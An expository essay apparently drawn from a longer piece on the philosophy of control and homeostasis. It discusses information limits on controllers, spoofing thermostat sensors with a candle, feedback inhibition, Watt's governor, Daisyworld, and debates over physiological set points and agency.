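Here ΔH_closed is the entropy a controller removes from the system with sensing, ΔH_open is the most it could remove without sensing, and I is the information it has about the system's state. Each bit of information lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy. Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, with a controller that can either flip it or leave it alone. Flipping it blindly leaves both positions equally likely, but a controller that senses the position can always set the switch to 0. In the table, ΔH_open is zero, so cancelling all eight kinds of weather takes three bits of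 information.

The ball needs no sensing. A push may leave it at any of eight places in the bowl, but it rolls to the bottom from all of them, which removes three bits of uncertainty about its position. Touchette and Lloyd allow for this through the term ΔH_open. Sensing is necessary when the available actions only rearrange the possibilities, but not when they are dissipative, meaning that many starting states lead to the same final state.

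But the room with a stuck heater is dissipative too. It returns to the same temperature from any starting point without sensing anything, but a lasting change in the weather shifts that temperature. Likewise, a steady wind would leave the ball resting in a different place for each of eight possible strengths. So information matters when disturbances last, which is also when the bathtub and the float-valve tank behave differently from each other.

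Information matters even more for a ball on top of an upturned bowl. If any small deviation doubles every second, a position measured to within a millimetre is certain only to within two millimetres a second later, unless the controller measures it again. The controller must gain at least one bit a second to stop this uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd derive a limit of this form for chaotic systems, in which small differences also grow exponentially. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025) build on their earlier finding that the amount of information *E. coli* acquires limits how fast it can climb a chemical gradient.

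But information in this sense is only correlation, so the doorway has it too. The heat flowing through the doorway takes a different value in each of the eight kinds of weather, so it carries three bits about the weather, just as the proportional controller's output does. We can count the doorway as a controller that has this information, or as part of the room, in which case no controller needs any. The Touchette and Lloyd limit applies once we have divided up the system, but it doesn't determine where we should divide it.

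### Fooling the sensor

The thermostat and the doorway respond very differently to a candle. Suppose the room with the proportional controller is at 17.5 °C and the heater is supplying 2.5 kW. A candle gives off about 80 W. If we put it under the thermostat and it keeps the sensor 15 °C warmer than the room air, the heater shuts off and stays off, and the room cools almost to the outdoor temperature of 5 °C. In the room with the doorway, the candle warms the air by less than a tenth of a degree wherever we put it, and the heat flow through the doorway falls by about 67 W.

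Heat flows through the doorway only because the room is colder than the hall. The deviation itself drives the correction, just as the marble's height makes it roll and the depth of the bathwater pushes water down the drain. In a thermostat, the deviation produces only a small signal, which controls a separate and much larger supply. Someone can therefore change the signal without first changing the room's temperature. Similarly, holding up the float in a toilet tank keeps the tank empty, and lifting the balls of Watt's governor deprives the engine of steam. But one can change the force on the marble only by moving it or changing the bowl.

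The objections to the other differences don't apply to this one. It does not depend on how we draw the loop, because our drawing doesn't affect whether the candle shuts off the heat. It is not enough for control, since a touch on a mousetrap also releases far more energy than it supplies. The signal must also act against the deviation. The difference comes in degrees, because the signal may direct a supply thousands of times larger than itself or only slightly larger. Still, a natural place to draw a line is where the correction can exceed the disturbance we add. It never does in the doorway and the tub, whereas a little heat in the right place can change a thermostat's output by any amount up to the limit of the heater.

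Nothing controls the temperature of a stirred tub of ice water, although it is steadier than that of most heated rooms. As long as ice remains, the water stays at 0 °C whether the air is at 10 or 20 °C, and even if we put in a 100 W heater. By the test for the controlled variable, the temperature therefore seems to be controlled. But it stays constant because the water is at a natural equilibrium between ice and liquid, where each extra joule melts just enough ice to absorb it. There is no place in the tub where a little warmth would make the ice absorb much more heat than we added, or stop absorbing it.

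The same kind of experiment could help show whether body weight has a set point or a settling point, since people would regain weight after a diet in either case. The decisive step is to change the signal from fat tissue without changing the fat. If an animal eats less when given extra doses of the hormone that fat releases, its appetite responds to the signal. Experimenters would then have to measure how much of a real change in weight this response reverses, because a feedback loop may be too weak to hold weight steady.

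### Bedau on value

Bedau would say that all this misses the point, and that the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom is not good for anyone or anything. He imagines a creature whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl, and people who use a marble in a bowl to measure how stable a surface is. The marble rolls exactly as before, but it now has a function and belongs to a system with a goal, because somebody benefits. By "good for" Bedau means more than "helps to continue". A vortex over a bathtub drain needs a supply of water, but water is not good for the vortex as it is for a plant, because only the plant can be better or worse off. He considers value necessary but not sufficient for having a goal, and allows that the benefit may only need to be intended by somebody.

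The marble organ does not isolate value as well as Bedau suggests. When the marble becomes an organ, its position starts to direct the creature's muscles, so the change adds a signal and a separate supply of energy as well as a beneficiary. Bedau replies that complexity alone does not create goals, since a solar system with many moons and rings has none. But nothing in a solar system senses a deviation and directs energy to correct it. Nothing in his elaborate pendulum does this either, since the electromagnet's power supply is not adjusted to the position of the bob. If a light sensor turned up the current whenever the bob swung away from the centre, the pendulum would be a controlled system, and it would be less obvious that it had no goal.

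To test Bedau's claim, we need a working controller that benefits nobody, such as the thermostat that came together by accident in a scrapyard, if it happens to keep an empty shed at 20 °C. Bedau would have to say that it has no goal, while Nagel would say that it has the same goal as a factory-made thermostat. They could agree that it controls the shed's temperature, which a candle under its sensor would show, and still disagree about whether it has a goal.

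## Where the set point lies and whether the controller is a separate part

In a house, the controller is a box on the wall with a dial for the set point. A bacterium has no such separate part, and physiologists disagree about whether anything in the human body corresponds to the dial. If control requires a separate controller with a stored set point, many systems that people call controlled may only be settling, as the water does in the bathtub.

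### The case for a separate subsystem

In *Biological regulation* (2015), Bich, Mossio and colleagues argue that an organism regulates itself only if it has a dedicated subsystem that is partly decoupled from the processes it regulates. They class simple negative feedback as "dynamic stability" rather than regulation. In dynamic stability, a whole network absorbs a disturbance through the connections between its parts.

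Their borderline case is feedback inhibition. An enzyme starts a chain of reactions, and the final product can bind to the enzyme away from its active site and switch it off. When the product builds up, the chain slows down. This is clearly negative feedback, but every step depends on the concentrations of chemicals that the chain makes and uses up, so Bich and colleagues find no regulator separate from what it regulates.

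They contrast this with the lac operon, a set of genes that *E. coli* uses to make three enzymes for digesting lactose. A repressor protein sits on the DNA and blocks the genes until lactose disables it. A second protein must also help to start the genes, and it does so only when glucose, the better fuel, is scarce. A cell holds only about four copies of the repressor, and lactose controls the genes by changing the shape of those copies rather than their number.

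From such cases, Bich and colleagues derive five conditions. The organism must make its own regulatory subsystem. The subsystem must work at its own pace, regardless of how much material passes through the basic metabolism. It must be triggered by a specific change in conditions, not by a change in its own concentration. It must then switch the organism from one way of working to another, and the new way must cope with the changed conditions. The system that steers *E. coli* also meets these conditions. The protein CheY carries the signal from the receptors to the motors that turn the flagella, and although metabolism supplies the energy, it does not determine when the signal is sent.

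A household thermostat comes close to meeting all the conditions except the first. It runs on a small current, responds to temperature, and switches the house between heating and cooling down. It fails the first condition because the house did not make it, and it lacks closure of constraints for the same reason.

Bich and colleagues argue that separate regulators have a practical advantage. In a network without them, a correction has to spread through many local interactions, which takes longer in larger networks. A separate regulator can act at once, and evolution can modify it without disturbing the metabolism. This is a good reason to expect separate regulators in complex organisms, but simpler feedback may still count as control.

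A candle placed near a thermostat can shut off the heater while the room gets cold, and feedback inhibition can fail in the same way. If a chemist adds a molecule that binds to the same site on the enzyme as the product but is useless to the cell, the chain of reactions shuts down while the cell runs out of the product. Feedback inhibition therefore has a signal that someone can falsify, even though it has no separate regulator. Decoupling from metabolism is also a matter of degree. In *E. coli*, metabolism produces the enzymes CheR and CheB, and their amounts determine the level to which receptor activity returns, even though they do not trigger the response.

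### A governor without a desired speed

Watt's governor has no separate sensor, because the arms that register the engine's speed also move the valve. Weinberger points out that the governor therefore could not work if it kept the speed constant, as the example of the extra loom showed.

Weinberger analyses the engine with a method devised by the economist Herbert Simon, in which the order of solving a set of equations gives the order of causes. In the short run, the speed determines the supply of steam through the arms. In the long run, the speed stops changing, which requires the turning force of the steam to equal that of the load. The load then determines the steam, which determines the angle of the arms and the speed. The speed, which the governor is meant to regulate, therefore comes last in the causal order, while the match between steam and load stays the same under every load.

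If a second motor turned the shaft at a constant speed, the arms would stay still and the steam supply would no longer match the load. Weinberger concludes that controlling a system can require leaving some of its variables free to change, whereas philosophers of causation often equate control with setting a variable to a chosen value.

Textbooks nevertheless include a "desired speed" in the governor's equations. Weinberger finds that in one standard treatment this quantity looks constant but has to change with the load, so it only represents the speed at which the engine settles. In another treatment, which has the fixed extra term, the desired speed is constant, but the engine does not generally reach it. The set point of the room's proportional controller was ambiguous in the same way.

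An integral controller returns to one speed under every load. To do so, it has to keep track of how far the speed has been from that value. Weinberger therefore holds that it has a set point in a sense that the governor does not. This argument establishes that there is one definite value, but not that some part of the controller stores it. *E. coli*, for example, returns to a receptor activity of r/b, though no molecule in the cell represents that ratio. Conversely, a part can store a value that the system does not reach. The dial on the room's proportional thermostat points to 20 °C, but the room settles at 17.5 °C.

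### A planet that steadies its own temperature

James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis holds that living things help keep the Earth habitable. Critics objected that this would require organisms to have foresight or to plan. As Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) recount in *Daisyworld*, Lovelock replied with an imaginary planet on which only black and white daisies grow. Watson and Lovelock (1983) gave the equations for this planet in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*.

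Both kinds of daisy have the same growth rate at a given local temperature T:

β = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − T)²

In Watson and Lovelock's Daisyworld model, black and white daisies spread at a rate proportional to the share of the planet that is still bare and to β, a growth factor that depends on the local temperature. β is highest at 22.5 °C and falls to zero at 5 and 40 °C. The daisies die at a constant rate of 0.3. Black daisies reflect 25% of the sunlight, bare ground 50% and white daisies 75%. With the model's parameter values, this difference makes a black patch 10 °C warmer than a white one.

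Black and white daisies can coexist only if they grow equally fast, because they share the same bare ground and die at the same rate. The growth curve is symmetrical about 22.5 °C, so the black patches must be at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C. Both then grow at a rate of 0.918. The bare share of the planet is therefore 0.3/0.918, or 33%, which leaves 67% for daisies.

The brightness of the sun does not appear anywhere in this calculation. A brighter sun changes only the proportions of black and white:

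| Brightness of the sun | Lifeless planet | Planet with daisies | Black cover | White cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.6 °C | 24.6 °C | 55% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 26.9 °C | 21.8 °C | 27% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 40.9 °C | 20.1 °C | 10% | 58% |

The lifeless planet warms by 30 degrees, while the living one cools by more than four because cool white patches cover a growing share of it. Wood and colleagues give 0.75 to 1.38 as the range of brightness in which both kinds survive.

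Watson and Lovelock stress that the daisies return to fixed temperatures although "no physically real reference temperature exists within the system". Daisies grow fastest at 22.5 °C, but nothing in the model compares their temperature with that value, and neither kind of daisy settles at it.

Heating the buds alone can still shift this planet's temperature. Suppose tiny heaters keep every bud 5 °C warmer than the ground around it but add almost nothing to the planet's heat. The buds still settle at 27.5 and 17.5 °C, so the ground around them must be 5 °C cooler than before. At a brightness of 1, white daisies spread to 47% of the planet, black ones shrink to 20%, and the average temperature falls from 21.8 to about 16 °C. A little heat at the buds has changed how much sunlight the whole planet absorbs, so the daisies act as sensors that direct a much larger supply of energy. This counts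 as control by the standard that separated the thermostat from the doorway. Bich and colleagues would presumably call it dynamic stability, since the daisies are both the sensors and the population that needs the right temperature.

The model is artificial in ways that matter when it is applied to the Earth. Downing (2002), in *Simulated Emergence of Distributed Environmental Control*, finds it contrived because it starts with the kinds of daisy it needs. Wood and colleagues add that each daisy changes the temperature of its own patch and of the planet in the same direction, which is uncommon in nature. Watson and Lovelock tested a version without this feature, in which white clouds form over the black daisies, so that they cool the planet. The white daisies die out, but the black ones steady the temperature alone. This works because the growth curve has a peak, so whichever way the daisies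 push the temperature, they eventually reach a region where more daisies mean slower growth.

#### Two reins

Harvey (2004), in *Homeostasis and rein control*, simplified the model further and found that any hat-shaped response combined with any feedback, positive or negative, can produce regulation. The term "rein control" comes from the physiologist Manfred Clynes, who proposed in 1969 that the body holds some quantities steady through opposed processes, each of which, like a rein, can pull but not push. A heater is a single rein, which is enough if it is always colder outdoors than in the room, but a room that also has to stay cool in summer needs a second one. On Daisyworld, the black daisies pull the temperature up and the white ones pull it down.

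The two kinds of daisy also compete for ground, so each rein weakens the other. Wood and colleagues explain that this kind of interference can remove the steady-state error, a task that otherwise requires something like an integral term. Peter Saunders and colleagues used the same idea in 1998 to analyse how the body regulates blood sugar. *Daisyworld and physiological rein control* presents both models as effective, robust and useful for describing some forms of biological regulation.

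Unlike a repaired thermostat, which can start work in a house at any ordinary temperature, Daisyworld may not recover from a breakdown. At a brightness of 1.3, the living planet stays at about 19 °C. If a disease killed all the daisies, the bare ground would warm to 47 °C, and a new white seedling would be at 42 °C, too hot to grow. The planet would stay lifeless until the sun dimmed. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. In *Hysteresis and the Limits of Homeostasis*, Dyke and Harvey (2005) found that hysteresis under rein control becomes more extensive when organisms tolerate a narrower range of conditions.

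### One thermostat in the brain, or several

The physiologist Harold Hammel proposed in 1965 that mammals have something like a thermostat in the preoptic area of the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. Neurons there respond to the temperature of the brain and send signals that make the body shiver, burn fat for heat or narrow the blood vessels in the skin. Bechtel and Bich quote Hammel's formula:

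R − R₀ = α(T_h − T_set)

R is the rate at which the body produces heat, R₀ is that rate at rest, T_h is the temperature in the hypothalamus, and T_set is the set point. For heat production, α is negative, so the body produces more heat when the hypothalamus is colder.

This is a proportional controller. Suppose a body produces 80 W at rest and an extra 50 W for each degree below 37 °C. Its temperature settles at 36 °C if it loses 130 W to its surroundings, and at 35 °C if it loses 180 W. The formula would give the same results with a resting rate of 30 W and a set point of 38 °C. Weinberger's doubt about the governor therefore applies to the best-known formula for a biological set point. The ambiguity is less serious here, because physiologists can measure how much heat a resting animal produces in comfortable surroundings. Hammel's set point then clearly means the temperature at which the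 extra heating begins, but the body does not have to contain a copy of that value.

Andrej Romanovsky argues that physiologists should give up the term "set point" because the preoptic area does not compare the body's temperature with a reference. In his view, the body's many responses to heat and cold work as "a federation of independent thermoeffector loops", each with its own sensors and way of acting. The body's temperature is a "balance point" where their effects cancel. An international commission of thermal physiologists took a similar view in its 2001 glossary, writing that a central reference signal "obviously does not exist explicitly".

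An experiment on rats supports the idea of separate loops. In 1970, Evelyn Satinoff and Joel Rutstein damaged the preoptic area and the tissue next to it, and the rats could no longer keep warm in the cold by internal means. But when the rats had a lever that turned on a heat lamp, they pressed it often enough to keep their temperature near normal. If the damaged area had held the only set point, the rats should not have known when to press.

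A room with two crude devices shows how a balance point can look like a set point. Suppose a heater supplies 1 kW for each degree below 21 °C and an air conditioner removes 1 kW for each degree above 19 °C. Between those temperatures, their combined effect in kilowatts is

(21 − T) − (T − 19) = 2(20 − T)

The room behaves as if it had one proportional controller set to 20 °C, although neither device has 20 as its setting. (The arrangement wastes energy, because at 20 °C each device uses its power to undo the work of the other.)

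#### The defence of set points

One defence of the term "set point" is that physiologists use it as a metaphor for a value that an animal defends, as Douglas Ramsay and Stephen Woods wrote in 2014. In that sense, the room with two devices has a set point of 20 °C. Romanovsky rejects even the metaphor because it encourages people to look for a single regulating process.

Fever is better evidence that internal responses and deliberate behaviour share something. People with a fever shiver and pile on blankets at a body temperature that would normally make them sweat, so both kinds of response are defending a higher temperature rather than failing to keep the body cool. The biologist Nicholas Mrosovsky called such changes in the defended level "rheostasis". Hibernation is another example. Hibernating mammals still regulate their temperature, but at a lower level, and they warm up from time to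 time, which lets them get rid of waste such as urea.

When several loops shift in the same direction, the shifts probably have a common cause. It could be a central set point or a chemical signal that reaches each loop separately, as a housekeeper might change the settings on the heater and then on the air conditioner.

#### What Bernard and Cannon meant

Bechtel and Bich think much of this dispute rests on a narrow idea of homeostasis from cybernetics. Bernard wrote of "relative constancy" and an "ensemble of mechanisms", and was concerned with whether the tissues could do their work. Cannon described ranges. In his example, blood sugar normally varies between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre. Serious symptoms appear at about 45, and above 180 the kidneys let sugar escape into the urine.

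Cannon's mechanisms also need no comparison with a set point. When blood sugar is high, some of it flows into the loose tissue under the skin and around the muscles, and it flows back when the level falls. This is like the heat that passes through the doorway from the hall. The liver and muscles also convert sugar into a storage form and back again. Cannon's homeostasis thus included both passive settling and control, and we cannot tell from the name alone which is at work.

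In 1988, Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer proposed replacing homeostasis with "allostasis", or stability through change. They held that the body adjusts many quantities together to meet the demands it expects. Insulin rises before a meal, for example, and blood pressure rises with activity, while the body may have to reduce other functions, such as immunity. If years of stress keep someone's blood pressure high, a drug that lowers it may achieve little because the body compensates in other ways. An allostatic treatment would try to reduce the stress or change how the body responds to it.

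Bechtel and Bich reply that Bernard and Cannon could have accepted all of this, because the purpose of regulation was always to keep the organism able to function. A rise in body temperature of one or two degrees during an infection can serve that purpose, while a rise of four or five does not. This reading makes the word "homeostasis" usefully broad again, but it leaves open whether the body contains a reference signal.

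Weinberger sees a simple form of allostasis in Watt's governor, which varies the steam to meet demand. The comparison holds for matching supply to demand, but allostasis also involves anticipation. The governor supplies more steam only after the engine has slowed, whereas insulin can rise before any sugar arrives.

### Could the room control the thermostat?

A colder room makes the heater work harder, which warms the room. Since each affects the other, one might equally say that the room controls the thermostat. Babcock and McShea's *Agency as Internal Control* adopts a definition from Skinner, by way of Dennett, that seems to allow this. Under this definition, A controls B if changes in A are reliably reflected in changes in B. If "reliably reflected" means correlated, then with good integral control the weather controls the heater, but the heater hardly controls the room.

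The test for the controlled variable does not immediately settle where the set point lies. An integral thermostat compensates for a weakened heater by raising its command until the room gets as much heat as before. The heat supply has then resisted a disturbance, so someone could say that the walls and the weather hold it at a set point of their own. This describes Weinberger's match between supply and demand from the demand side.

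The candle breaks the symmetry between thermostat and room, because a small signal directs a large supply only on the thermostat's side of the loop. Bich and colleagues likewise define control in organisms as an asymmetric interaction, such as an enzyme speeding up a reaction without being used up. The furnace's valve similarly controls the flow of gas without being used up by it.

Some loops have control on both sides. If a room contains a heater set to 21 °C and an air conditioner set to 19 °C, both with integral action, each counteracts the other, and both increase their output until one reaches its limit. It would be arbitrary to call one machine the controller and the other the thing it controls.

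#### Agency as control from within

Babcock and McShea argue that a goal-directed thing is always guided by a larger field around it. The polarised light of the sky, for example, guides a dung beetle straight away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal its ball. When experimenters hid the sky with little shields over the beetles' heads, the beetles lost their way. On this view, even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity guides it.

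On this theory, a system is an agent to the extent that the guiding fields are inside it. Babcock and McShea compare a swimmer carried away from a beach by a current with one who swims away to escape noisy children. Only the second acts as an agent, because large-scale activity in that swimmer's own brain directs the muscles. A system with more levels of guidance inside it generally has more agency, so a beetle has more than a bacterium and a human has more than a beetle. Even a hurricane has a little, since its large rotating flow shapes the eye and the surrounding wall of cloud.

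By this reasoning, a thermostat on its own has hardly any agency, because the temperature of the surrounding air guides it. The house as a whole would have some, because it contains both the air and the thermostat. This fits the intuition that an agent has to direct itself. But a small thermostat directs the temperature of a large room, so size is a poor guide to which part is in control. Skinner's definition doesn't settle the question either, because in a feedback loop each part can count as controlling the other.

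The theory also implies that a bacterium has more agency when it swims aimlessly than when it swims towards food, because nothing outside it guides aimless swimming. Babcock and McShea accept this and say that organisms do best with a moderate amount of agency. By their measure, a thermostat with a disconnected sensor would also have more agency than one that works. The measure may capture independence from the surroundings, but a controller has to depend on its surroundings to correct them.

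### How to find a set point

Suppose physiologists suspect that certain neurons hold the set point for body temperature. They could change the activity of those neurons and see whether the animal settles at a new temperature and defends it, warming itself when cooled below it and cooling itself when heated above it.

This would not be enough, because an error in the sensor has the same effect. If a candle makes the sensor of an integral thermostat set to 20 °C read 3 °C too high, the room settles at 17 °C, and the thermostat holds it there despite open windows and fan heaters. Turning the dial down to 17 °C produces the same room temperature, but the sensor then settles at 17 °C, whereas with the candle it settles at 20 °C. The physiologists would therefore have to record the temperature-sensing neurons separately and check that their signal had moved to match the new body temperature.

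They would also need to rule out a balance point. When it is 20 °C outdoors, the room with the two crude devices settles at 20 °C, but unplugging the air conditioner raises the temperature to 20.8 °C. If one dial set both devices to 20 °C, unplugging either would make no difference on such a day. The corresponding experiment is to block one response at a time in an animal whose surroundings require neither heating nor cooling. If the set point is shared, changing the suspected neurons should also shift the thresholds for shivering, sweating and seeking warmth by the same amount.

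Finally, the physiologists could hold the activity of these neurons constant and give the animal an infection that normally causes fever. If the neurons are the set point, the animal's temperature should not change. If a fever develops anyway, the set point is somewhere else, or it may not be in any one part.
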